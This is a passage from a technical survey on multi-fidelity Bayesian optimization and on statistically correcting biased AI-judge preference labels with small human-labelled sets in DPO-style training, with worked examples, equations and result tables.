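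The designer fits one Gaussian process to the coarse results and another to the fine ones. Each gives an upper bound on the fine score, and the lower of the two is the one to use:

$$\varphi(x) = \min\Big\{\mu_{\text{lo}}(x) + \beta^{1/2}\sigma_{\text{lo}}(x) + \zeta,\;\; \mu_{\text{hi}}(x) + \beta^{1/2}\sigma_{\text{hi}}(x)\Big\}$$

The designer next simulates the wing with the highest $\varphi$. If the coarse margin at that wing, $\beta^{1/2}\sigma_{\text{lo}}(x)$, is at least a threshold $\gamma$, the designer runs the coarse simulation, and otherwise the fine one. The threshold keeps the designer from refining the coarse estimate indefinitely. Even an exact coarse score would determine the fine score only to within $\pm\zeta$, so there is little point in shrinking the margin far below $\zeta$. One choice with some theoretical support is $\gamma = \zeta\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the ratio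 of coarse to fine cost. Cheaper coarse runs lower $\gamma$, so the designer does more of them before the first fine one.

Suppose the designer compares two families of wings, A and B, by their lift-to-drag ratio, where higher is better. The two simulations never differ by more than $\zeta = 1$, and a coarse run uses 1/25 as much compute as a fine one, so $\gamma = 1 \times \sqrt{1/25} = 0.2$. To keep the arithmetic short, each family gets a single estimate and margin, and one step may include several runs. Each bound from the coarse simulation is the estimate plus the margin plus $\zeta$.

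| Step | Upper bound for A | Upper bound for B | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 + 2 + 1 = 20 | 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 | Coarse, A |
| 2 | 16.5 + 0.4 + 1 = 17.9 | 18 | Coarse, B |
| 3 | 17.9 | 15.2 + 0.8 + 1 = 17.0 | Coarse, A |
| 4 | 16.5 + 0.1 + 1 = 17.6 | 17.0 | Fine, A (coarse margin is below 0.2) |
| 5 | 16.8 + 0.1 = 16.9, from the fine run | 17.0 | Coarse, B (coarse margin is still 0.8) |
| 6 | 16.9 | 15.2 + 0.1 + 1 = 16.3 | A wins |

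Family B never gets a fine run, because it would still score below A even with the largest error that $\zeta$ allows. If the fine run on A had scored 15.9, A's bound would have dropped to 16.0, and the designer would have done a fine run on B. But if the designer is wrong about $\zeta$, and B would score 17.5 in a fine run, the search ends on the wrong family and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

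Kandasamy and colleagues generalized the example. A point is good if its cheap score is within $\zeta$ of the best expensive score. Every good point has an expensive score within $2\zeta$ of the best, and no other point can be the best. They proved that almost all the expensive queries fall in a slightly larger set, defined with $\zeta + 3\gamma$ in place of $\zeta$. The remaining error then depends on the size of this set instead of the whole space. It still shrinks with the square root of the number of expensive queries, as it would without a cheap source, so the saving comes entirely from searching a smaller set.

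In practice the designer doesn't know $\zeta$. Kandasamy and colleagues start it at 1% of the range of the first results. Whenever a fine result differs from the coarse model's prediction by more than $\zeta$, they run the coarse source at the same point. If the two results also differ by more than $\zeta$, they set $\zeta$ to twice the difference. This catches wings that the coarse simulation overrates, because those wings get a fine run, but it can miss underrated wings, which may never get one.

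The MF-GP-UCB experiments also included a simpler method, which searches with the cheap source alone and then queries the expensive one at the points the cheap source scored highest, in descending order. Best-of-$n$ selection followed by a human check of the top few answers works the same way. On the test functions, this method often stalled near the cheap source's peak, and further expensive queries barely helped. MF-GP-UCB did better, but its advantage depended on the relative cost of the two sources. On one function with eight inputs, the experiments varied the cost of a cheap query from 0.01 to 0.5 times that of an expensive one, and at 0.5 MF-GP-UCB did no better than ignoring the cheap source.

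### Buying information about the best value

The worst-case gap is a crude summary of how two sources relate. It ignores the possibility that a coarse simulation is wrong by a steady 3 points everywhere, in which case it would rank wings perfectly. Takeno, Fukuoka and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Max-value Entropy Search and its parallelization*, fit one joint Gaussian process to all the sources, so that the data determine how closely they move together. Their rule, multi-fidelity max-value entropy search or MF-MES, then picks the point $x$ and source $m$ that maximize

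$$a(x,m) = \frac{I\big(f_*;\, f^{(m)}_x \mid \mathcal{D}\big)}{\lambda^{(m)}}$$

Here $f_*$ is the highest value of the expensive source, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data so far and $\lambda^{(m)}$ is the price of querying source $m$. The numerator is the mutual information, the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about $f_*$. If a fine run on some wing would give 0.5 bits and a coarse run 0.05 bits at 1/25 of the price, the coarse run is the better choice because it gives information at a rate of 1.25 bits for the price of one fine run.

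Takeno and colleagues calculate how much knowing the maximum would narrow the prediction of a query's result. Because mutual information is symmetric, this equals the information the result would give about the maximum, and it is manageable to compute. They draw about ten plausible functions from the fitted model and record the peak of each. For each peak, they assume that the expensive score at the candidate point cannot exceed it, and compute how much this narrows the prediction for the source being queried. They then average over the peaks and divide by the price of the query. The calculation has a closed formula for the expensive source and takes a one-dimensional integral for a cheap one.

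After a low-fidelity query at a point $x$, the remaining variance in the high-fidelity value there is $\sigma_{\text{hi}}^2(x)\,(1-\rho_x^2)$. Here $\rho_x$ is the model's current correlation between the two sources at $x$, a local version of the correlation in the estimation problem. The query therefore reduces the variance little where $\rho_x$ is near zero. *Combining Multi-Fidelity Modelling and Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2022) names this joint model as the main advantage of MF-MES over multi-fidelity confidence bounds, which treat each source independently. MF-MES also needs no $\zeta$ and no threshold.

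Takeno and colleagues found that MF-MES lowered the error at least as fast as the best alternative on three synthetic functions and one problem from materials science. It was also clearly faster than the same rule restricted to the most accurate source. The materials problem was to choose two simulation parameters from 62,500 candidate settings so that the shape of particles in an alloy matched an electron microscope image. The least demanding version of the simulation needed a twelfth as much computation as the most accurate one.

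### Trust regions

Both rules search the whole space and depend on a statistical model of it. An older approach requires much less. The designer improves one wing step by step and only has to decide how far to follow the coarse simulation before checking it. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) adapts a standard optimization technique to make that decision.

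Let $f$ be the fine simulation's drag, which should go down, and $x_k$ the current wing. The designer uses the coarse model $a_k$ to find the best change $s$ whose length is at most a radius $\delta_k$, then runs the fine simulation once on the result and computes the ratio of actual to predicted improvement:

$$r = \frac{f(x_k) - f(x_k+s)}{f(x_k) - a_k(x_k+s)}$$

Typical cutoffs for the ratio of actual to predicted improvement are 0.10 and 0.75. Say the current drag is 100 and the coarse model predicts 90 for a new wing. If the fine simulation gives 91, the ratio is 0.9, so the designer keeps the new wing and enlarges the radius, up to a cap. If it gives 96, the ratio is 0.4 and the radius stays at the length of the last step. If it gives 99.5, the ratio is 0.05, so the designer keeps the slightly better wing but shortens the next step. If it gives 102, the new wing is worse, so the designer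 goes back to the old one and shortens the step. The radius doesn't shrink when the coarse model underestimates the improvement. If the model predicted 95 and the fine simulation gave 90, the ratio would be 2, and the radius would grow.

The proof that this converges rests on two matching conditions, which the coarse model must meet afresh at every step:

$$a_k(x_k) = f(x_k), \qquad \nabla a_k(x_k) = \nabla f(x_k)$$

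Any smooth coarse model $a$ can satisfy them after a correction, for instance

$$a_k(x) = a(x) + \big[f(x_k) - a(x_k)\big] + \big[\nabla f(x_k) - \nabla a(x_k)\big]^\top (x - x_k)$$

When the coarse model matches the fine simulation's value and slope at $x_k$, its error grows roughly with the square of the distance from $x_k$. Halving the radius then quarters the error but only halves the predicted improvement, provided that the step achieves at least a fixed fraction of the improvement predicted from the slope (the "fraction of Cauchy decrease" condition). The ratio of actual to predicted improvement therefore approaches 1 as the radius shrinks, and the designer eventually finds a step that works, unless the slope is already zero. As a result, the search converges to a stationary point of the fine simulation, usually a local optimum, from any starting wing.

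A bad coarse model slows this search but doesn't lead it to a wrong solution, because each step must pass a check against the fine simulation. A developer can apply the same check to a policy after each stretch of training, using human labels in place of the fine simulation. But the guarantee is only local, and Peherstorfer and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't apply without gradients of the fine simulation. They also describe a gradient-free variant that interpolates between fine-simulation results instead.

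### When a poor source makes the search worse

Methods based on Gaussian processes have no such check, and an unhelpful source can do lasting damage to their results. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) tested MF-MES on the six-input Hartmann function, a standard test problem. When the cheap source was a biased version of the same function at a fifth of the cost, the search was faster than with the expensive source alone. When they used the unrelated Rosenbrock function as the cheap source instead, the search did worse on average over 100 repetitions than with the expensive source alone, and it never caught up. Even when they raised the unrelated source's cost to 0.8 times that of the expensive one, MF-MES still spent 82% of the budget on it.

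A rule that buys information ought to notice that it is getting none. But it computes the information from its own model, and the model can be slow to learn that the sources are unrelated. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that this is where the money went. The kernel in their main tests multiplies a kernel over inputs by a term for the sources,

$$k_{\text{IS}}(\ell,\ell') = c + (1-\ell)^{1+\delta}(1-\ell')^{1+\delta}$$

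where $\ell$ is a source's degree of fidelity and equals 1 for the expensive source. The covariance between the cheap and expensive values is then $c$, the same as the expensive source's own variance. That is what results if the cheap source equals the expensive one plus an independent smooth error. Such a model can accommodate an irrelevant source only by making the error very large. It also has no way to represent a cheap source that is the expensive one upside down, though such a source would be perfectly good for estimation. Two other kernels gave similar results.

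Their remedy, robust multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization (rMFBO), runs a cautious search alongside the ordinary one. The cautious search proposes a point as if only the expensive source existed. The ordinary one proposes a point and a source, and the designer follows it only under two conditions:

$$\sigma_{\text{MF}}(x^{\text{cautious}}) \le c_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I(f_*;\, f^{(\ell)}_x)}{\lambda_\ell} \ge c_2$$

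The first condition is that the joint model already predicts the expensive result at the cautious point accurately, so skipping that run loses little. The model's prediction then replaces the missing result in the cautious search's data. The second condition is that the candidate query is informative enough to justify the resources it uses. If either condition fails, the designer does the expensive run at the cautious point.

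Mikkola and colleagues proved a "no harm" theorem for this method. Given one extra expensive query, its final error exceeds that of the search without a cheap source by at most $\varepsilon \max\{T\hat{M}_T d^{\,T+1}, 2\}$, with a probability that the designer can raise by tightening $c_1$. Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $T$ is the number of expensive queries that the budget would buy, and $\hat{M}_T$ measures how sensitive each choice is to earlier data. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a confidence setting of 90%, $c_1$ is about 0.05. But the bound grows exponentially with $T$, and they say it is useful only in the first rounds. With six inputs, $d^{\,T+1}$ is already 1,296 at $T = 3$.

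The better evidence for rMFBO is experimental. With the Rosenbrock function as the cheap source, it performed close to the search that had no cheap source, and with the informative source it kept much of the speedup. On a problem with one useful and two poor or irrelevant sources, the ordinary methods gave about 40% of their queries to the bad ones, which rMFBO largely avoided. Its caution can hurt performance when the cheap source is excellent. In one such test, which tuned a prediction model for diabetes, one of the two robust versions started better than its ordinary counterpart but then fell behind it. (Mikkola and colleagues mainly treated human experts as the unreliable cheap source, the reverse of the situation in preference tuning.) *Robust Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel and Partition* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a search that divides up the space and relies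 less on assumptions about how the sources are related.

### Which correlations and prices have paid

Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, measured how good and how cheap the second source has to be. They ran both sources on 100 sampled points and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in the expensive results that a straight-line fit on the cheap results explains. Then they compared the budgets that the multi-fidelity search and the search using only the expensive source needed to achieve 90% of the improvement that the expensive source alone eventually reached. A 50% discount means that the multi-fidelity search needed half the money.

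| Problem | $R^2$ | Cost ratio | Best discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials that separate xenon from krypton | 0.98 | 0.065 | 68% |
| Solvation energy of molecules | 0.88 | 0.1 | 59% |
| Polarizability of molecules | 0.99 | 0.167 | 56% |
| Branin test function, good source | over 0.9 | 0.1 | 53% |
| Park test function, good source | over 0.9 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Polarizability, source deliberately degraded | 0.49 | 0.5 | 7% |
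| Branin, poor source | under 0.75 | 0.5 | −7% |
| Park, poor source | under 0.75 | 0.5 | −11% |

In the degraded polarizability test, the 7% came from a version of MF-MES. A second rule, based on expected improvement, scored −100%, the value the study assigns when a search never reaches the target. The discounts also depend on the target. On the test functions, they turned negative when Sabanza-Gil and colleagues required the search to match all of the single-source search's improvement instead of 90%, so the cheap source helped the search get near the optimum but not the rest of the way.

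They advise looking for an $R^2$ above 0.8 and a cost ratio below 0.1, and using the expensive source alone otherwise. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated experimentation, also says the cheap source must be informative enough to justify its cost, but gives no numbers. The 0.8 threshold is stricter than the break-even rule for estimation, under which a control variate starts to help at a squared correlation of 0.33 when the cost ratio is 0.1. The difference is partly caution, since all three successful chemistry problems had an $R^2$ above 0.85 and the study provides little evidence about real problems with an intermediate $R^2$. But a mediocre source can also do more harm in a search, because it can lead the search to spend its budget in the wrong region, while a poorly chosen control variate coefficient only adds noise to an unbiased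 estimate.

AI judges easily meet the price condition but fall far short on $R^2$. The judge that Banerjee and colleagues checked against two human readers had squared correlations of only about 0.19 and 0.27 with their verdicts, if the comparisons were balanced. Part of the shortfall comes from the readers' own inconsistency. Dividing by the correlation between the two readers, about 0.6, gives rough squared correlations of 0.32 and 0.45 with what readers think on average. A judge may do better at comparing whole policies, because averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise, but it doesn't remove a bias shared across prompts, such as one toward long answers.

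### Which assumptions a proxy reward can meet

MF-GP-UCB, MF-MES and rMFBO require the price of querying each source, which a developer knows. They also require the cheap source to stay the same from one query to the next, and a frozen reward model meets this condition. Their other assumptions are harder to meet for text.

MF-GP-UCB needs a useful bound, $\zeta$, on the proxy's worst error. The earlier example was a proxy that is perfect except on 1% of answers, which are worthless but get the top score. Its worst error is the full range of the scale, and with $\zeta$ that large, the proxy can't rule out any answers. A pilot sample won't provide a better bound. If 100 sampled answers contain no gross errors, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3%, and an optimizer searches for those answers.

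The Gaussian process methods need a kernel under which similar answers have similar rewards. Kernels for text exist, and *GIBBON* (2021), which develops another information-based search rule, cites work on Gaussian processes over strings and molecules. But human judgment may not be smooth under such a kernel, since adding the word "not" to a medical answer barely changes the text and can make it dangerous. The smoothness assumption is more plausible for a fixed pool of answers, where the model only has to help choose which comparisons to send to people, than for a policy that can write anything. MF-MES and rMFBO depend on the kernel twice, because they also use the joint model to judge whether the proxy is worth querying.

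The trust-region proof requires the proxy reward to match the human reward in both value and gradient. Adding a constant to the proxy can match the value, but this doesn't help because a constant changes no preference under the Bradley-Terry model. Matching the gradient would help, but there is no gradient with respect to an answer, which is a string of discrete words. There is one with respect to the policy's parameters, since a small change in them changes the average human reward smoothly. However, there may be billions of parameters, and the developer would have to estimate the gradient from noisy human labels at every step, which would largely defeat the purpose of having a proxy. The ratio test requires only the predicted and actual average improvement, and a developer can measure both on a sample of the policy's answers.

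The search methods are best suited to choosing a few settings of the training run, such as the KL coefficient $\beta$ or the learning rate. There are few inputs, the win rate probably varies smoothly with them, and each query returns an average over many answers. However, AI labels save proportionally less here, because the developer must train a policy before anyone can judge it. Suppose training costs 200 dollars and the evaluation uses 500 comparisons, at 1 dollar each for people or 1 cent each for an AI judge. A new setting then costs 700 dollars with human labels and 205 dollars with AI labels. The cost ratio is 0.29 instead of 0.01, well above the limit that Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend. With a 20-dollar training run, it would be about 0.05.

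## Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Search rules can help a developer choose a learning rate, but most preference labels are used in the training loss. The simplest way to combine human and AI labels there is pooling, which means training on both as if they were equally reliable. Several recent methods instead use a small set of human labels to measure how much the AI labels distort the loss, then subtract that distortion.

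### Why pooling fails

On a group of similar prompts, people might prefer the longer of two answers 40% of the time, while an AI judge prefers it 70% of the time. If a developer pools 1,000 human labels with 9,000 AI labels, the longer answer wins in 67% of the combined labels, so DPO teaches the policy to favour longer answers even though people usually prefer the shorter ones. Liu and colleagues describe training on AI labels as replacing the human preference probability with the judge's. Pooling replaces it with a weighted average of the two, and every extra AI label increases the judge's weight. In this example, the policy learns to favour shorter answers only if human labels outnumber AI labels by more than two to one.

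Random errors do much less damage. If the judge copied the human verdicts and flipped 40% of them at random, it would prefer the longer answer 48% of the time. The pooled share would be 47%, which is too close to a coin toss but on the correct side. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that a developer who knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can undo such errors without any clean labels. Their loss is

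$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss, and on average it equals the loss on clean labels. The price is a larger error. Their bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is five at a flip rate of 40%, so the developer needs 25 times as many labels to make up for it.

This works because every pair has the same chance of a flip, but real judges' errors depend on the pair. *PromptOps* (2026) lists biases towards answers in a certain position, long or fluent answers, and answers from the judge's own model family, and notes that a more capable judge doesn't eliminate them.

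Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured in *DeDPO* how pooling affects image generators, which developers can also tune with a form of DPO. They added increasing numbers of AI-labelled pairs to a fixed set of about 1,200 human-labelled ones. The pooled model's PickScore, an automatic rating trained on people's choices between images, peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, below the 21.76 from human labels alone.

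### Subtracting the measured gap

For a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let the policy's margin be

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Let $h$ be 1 if a person prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the AI label for the same pair. The DPO loss is then $\ell(m,h) = \log(1+e^m) - hm$. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ pairs that have both labels, the corrected loss is

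$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(m_i,g_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(m_j,g_j) - \ell(m_j,h_j)\big]$$

This is prediction-powered inference applied to the training loss, so for any fixed policy its expected value is the loss on human labels, however biased the judge is. Because $\ell$ is linear in the label, the bracket simplifies to $(h_j-g_j)\,m_j$, which is zero wherever the person and the judge agree. In the example with the longer answers, $h-g$ averages $-0.3$, which corrects the judge's 70% to 40%.

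The shared pairs must again be a random sample, and the judge must not have been trained on them. A judge fine-tuned on their human labels will agree with those labels more often than with people in general, so the measured gap will be too small. For this reason, Pham and colleagues prefer a pretrained judge to a model that labels its own training data.

### Multifidelity Monte Carlo as a training loss

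Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model with Both Human and Artificial Intelligence Feedback Data*, transferred the engineers' method directly. Their loss with one AI judge starts from the human labels:

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(m_i,h_i) + \alpha\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(m_i,g_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(m_i,g_i)\right]$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the corrected loss above, except that the $N$ pairs now include the $n$ shared ones. With several judges, ranked from most to least human-like, the loss has one bracketed term per judge. Judge $k$ labels $N_k$ pairs, and its term is the difference between its average loss over all $N_k$ pairs and its average loss over the $N_{k-1}$ pairs that the next better source has labelled.

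A pilot sample of $m_0$ pairs supplies the numbers for the allocation. The developer first tunes the policy on its human labels. At this tuned policy, the developer computes the variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the loss under each source's labels ($k=0$ for people) and its covariance $C_k$ with the human loss. With $c_k$ for the price of a label and $W$ for the budget, the allocation problem is

$$\min_{\alpha,\,N}\;\; \frac{\sigma_0^2}{N_0} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\big(2C_k - \alpha_k\sigma_k^2\big)\,\frac{N_k - N_{k-1}}{N_k\,N_{k-1}} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_kN_k \le W$$

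subject to $m_0 \le N_0 \le N_1 \le \dots \le N_K$. The best coefficients are again the slopes $\alpha_k = C_k/\sigma_k^2$, which leaves only the sample sizes to search over. If one judge is free, the developer can use it without limit and drop every judge ranked below it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on TinyLlama, a small language model, with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 as judges. They scored each tuned model by how often its answers to 80 yes-or-no questions matched people's.

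| Training labels | Mean agreement over five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human and three AI judges | 31.9% | 2.9 |
| Human and one AI judge | 30.7% | 2.4 |
| Human only | 29.4% | 2.6 |
| Best AI judge only | 27.9% | 2.0 |
| None (before tuning) | 27.2% | 1.3 |

This is very weak evidence. One judge added about one more correct answer per 80 questions (less than one standard error), and three judges added about two (1.5 standard errors). A coin toss would match people on about half of the questions, so scores near 30% suggest that many of the model's answers were unusable. The experiment also fixed the sample sizes at 1,000 human labels and 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 AI labels, so it did not test the allocation. With 1,500 AI labels to 1,000 human ones, even a single judge that always agreed with people could have removed only a third of the variance.

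The theory has a gap too. Zhang and colleagues state that their loss has a lower variance than the human average at every policy, and they require only positive coefficients and positively correlated losses. But a control variate reduces variance only while its coefficient lies between zero and twice its best value, which with one judge means

$$0 < \alpha < \frac{2C_1}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The best coefficient is estimated at one policy, but the range of coefficients that reduce variance shifts as the policy changes. At the start of tuning, the claimed variance reduction is impossible with any coefficient. The policy still equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero, every loss is $\log 2$, and the variance is already zero.

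The gradients do vary at the start, and they determine the first steps of training. The human label gives a pair the gradient $(\tfrac12-h)\nabla m$, and the AI label gives it $(\tfrac12-g)\nabla m$. These gradients are identical when the labels agree and opposite when they disagree. If disagreements are unrelated to the size of the gradient, and the average gradient is small compared with its spread, their correlation is $2a-1$, the same as for balanced win rates, where $a$ is the agreement rate. So at $\alpha=1$ the correction again helps only if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time.

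### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do set the coefficient to 1. Their debiased DPO, or DDPO, uses the corrected loss and allows for human-labelled answers that came from a different model, as they would if the developer took them from a public dataset. It multiplies the correction for each shared pair by a density-ratio weight

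$$\omega = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ wrote the AI-labelled answers and $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ the human-labelled ones. If $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ gives each of two answers three times as much probability, their pair counts nine times. The weights can become extreme, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens. If one model makes each token of a 200-token answer just 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000.

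Xia and colleagues bound how much reward the tuned policy loses relative to the best policy:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta b}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat\omega-\omega\|\right]\right)$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the set of possible policies is, and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. The term $\sqrt{v/N}$ is sampling error from the AI-labelled pairs and shrinks as the developer adds more. The term $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$ comes from the human labels. With 5% disagreement, it is as small as $\sqrt{v/n}$ would be with 20 times as many human labels. The last term comes from errors in the estimated weights $\hat\omega$ and vanishes if the same model wrote all the answers.

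Dividing by $\beta$ makes the bound worse when the KL penalty is weak, since small errors in reward then move the policy a long way. The constant $b$ is a lower limit on both the weights and the reference policy's probability for any answer. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the bound is far too loose to give a usable number. The bound does show how the error scales, but the $O$ notation omits constants that matter. At the start of tuning, the correction has $4\nu$ times the variance of the human-label average, so it is less noisy only when $\nu$ is below a quarter.

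The DDPO tests used language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In most of them, Xia and colleagues made the "AI" labels by randomly flipping 40% of the correct labels, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. In the last test, a small Qwen model was the judge and a larger one stood in for people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates in percent. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are.

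| Task and source of cheap labels | Temperature | Before tuning | Pooled | DDPO | All good labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | – | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, random flips | 0.1 | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Summaries, random flips | 1.0 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 0.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 0.7 | 49.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
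| Dialogue, small AI judge | 0.1 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Dialogue, small AI judge | 0.7 | 50.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 84.5 |

Chowdhury and colleagues' loss can handle random flips, which are noise, without a shared set, so the test with a real judge is more informative. DDPO's gains were smaller in that test. It closed 53% to 60% of the gap between pooling and all good labels, compared with 77% or more under random flips, although the agreement rates were almost the same. None of the DDPO tests combined labels from real people with labels from a real AI judge. In the last test, the larger Qwen model supplied the training target and also graded the final answers.

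Xia and colleagues left out the most important comparison, which is training on only the good labels from the shared pairs. With 38% disagreement, $4\nu$ is about 1.5, so early in training the corrected gradient is noisier than the gradient from those human labels alone, however many AI labels the developer adds. DDPO clearly beats pooling, but these tests can't show that adding AI labels is better than using the human labels alone.

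Pham and colleagues did include that baseline, with real human labels and a judge that agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. On one dataset, with a quarter of the pairs human-labelled, the correction raised the PickScore from 21.76 to 21.91 for an older image generator and from 22.57 to 22.83 for a newer one. Those scores roughly matched training on human labels for every pair. On a second dataset the gains were 0.05 and 0.07. It is hard to explain why the older generator still reached 21.90 when they used CLIP, an older image-text model whose labels matched people's only about half the time. Random labels would match about as often, so part of the improvement in that test probably came from something other than information about preferences.

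### A loss without a floor

Ordinary DPO loss can't fall below zero, but these corrected losses can. When a person prefers the first answer and the judge prefers the second, the DDPO correction for that pair is $-\omega m/n$, so the policy can lower the loss without limit by raising the margin $m$. In Zhang and colleagues' loss, the same pair contributes about $-\alpha(1/n-1/N)\,m$ once $m$ is large, so a smaller coefficient only slows the fall. Plain DPO can also push up margins on pairs it has memorized, but its gradient shrinks as the margins grow, while the slope of the corrected losses stays constant.

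Pham and colleagues rewrote their version as an ordinary loss with altered target labels. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels, a pair on which the person and the judge disagree gets a target of 4 or $-3$ instead of 1 or 0. No probability can reach either target, so training keeps pushing the model's prediction for that pair further in the same direction.

This is harmless if the policy has to treat similar pairs alike, because the AI-labelled pairs then limit the margins. But a large network can memorize individual pairs. Suppose it leaves the AI-labelled pairs at their starting loss of $\log 2$ and learns only the disagreements, which are 38% of the shared pairs. With equal weights, the DDPO loss turns negative once the margins on those disagreements pass about 1.8. At $\beta=0.1$ and 200 tokens per answer, each token's probability only has to change by about 5% to reach that margin,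 up for one answer and down for the other.

The proofs rule out this failure by assumption. Zhang and colleagues assume a compact set of parameters on which the loss can't change arbitrarily fast, so the loss has a minimum. Xia and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which bound the margins, and a policy class of limited flexibility, so that the policy can't memorize all the shared pairs once there are enough of them. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded policies to keep the variance of their loss finite, because its negative term applies to every pair. A model with billions of parameters and a thousand human labels satisfies these conditions formally but not in practice. Pham and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps at very low learning rates, which may be why they saw no such failure.

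Classifiers trained on similar losses have failed in this way. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, found that test error began to climb at about the point where the training loss went negative, and that the problem was worse in flexible networks. Weight decay and dropout, the usual remedies for overfitting, didn't help. They instead changed the parts of the loss that should never be negative, for instance by taking their absolute values. *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2023) adds a penalty that applies only when the loss drops below zero. Such changes introduce a bias, but *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) proves for a related loss that the bias disappears as the amount of data grows. In preference tuning, the simplest precaution is to watch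 the corrected loss and stop training well before it reaches zero.

### Double robustness

Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), does without the Bradley-Terry model. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the tuned policy's answer to the reference policy's, minus a KL penalty. In each round, the policy writes new answers and the AI judge compares them with reference answers, which gives a first estimate of that probability. DIPO then subtracts the judge's bias, which it estimates from the human-labelled pairs:

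$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-h_j)\left(\omega_j^{(1)}-\omega_j^{(2)}\right), \qquad \omega^{(1)} = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

The weight $\omega^{(2)}$ does not change when the two answers are swapped. The weights make old pairs stand in for the comparisons the current policy would produce.

The resulting estimate is doubly robust, so with enough data it is correct if either the judge or the weights are correct. If the judge's probabilities match people's, $g-h$ averages zero on every pair, so errors in the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the sum measures the judge's error on the current policy's answers, and subtracting it removes the error. When both are slightly off, the remaining error is roughly the product of the two errors, so 10% in each leaves about 1%. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025),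 in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, had earlier brought this idea to preference tuning from causal inference, where it combines a model of who receives a treatment with a model of how patients respond.

If the judge has a lasting bias, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the weights, which get less reliable as the policy moves away from the labelled answers. Both groups clip extreme weights to keep training stable, but clipping a correct weight brings back some of the bias. Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO's estimate has the lowest possible variance, but the proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, so it doesn't cover the biased judge the method is meant for.

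In the DIPO tests, AI models supplied all the "human" labels. Pooled IPO optimizes the same objective on the pooled labels, and sampled IPO is an older offline method that does not correct for the judge. The last two rows use a real AI judge with 78% agreement. The figures are again win rates in percent.

| Task and source of cheap labels | Temperature | Pooled IPO | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | All good labels |
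|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | – | 79.9 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Summaries, random flips | 0.1 | 66.2 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 77.6 | 85.3 |
| Summaries, random flips | 1.0 | 54.7 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 83.9 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 0.1 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 0.7 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Summaries, AI judge | 0.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 84.3 |
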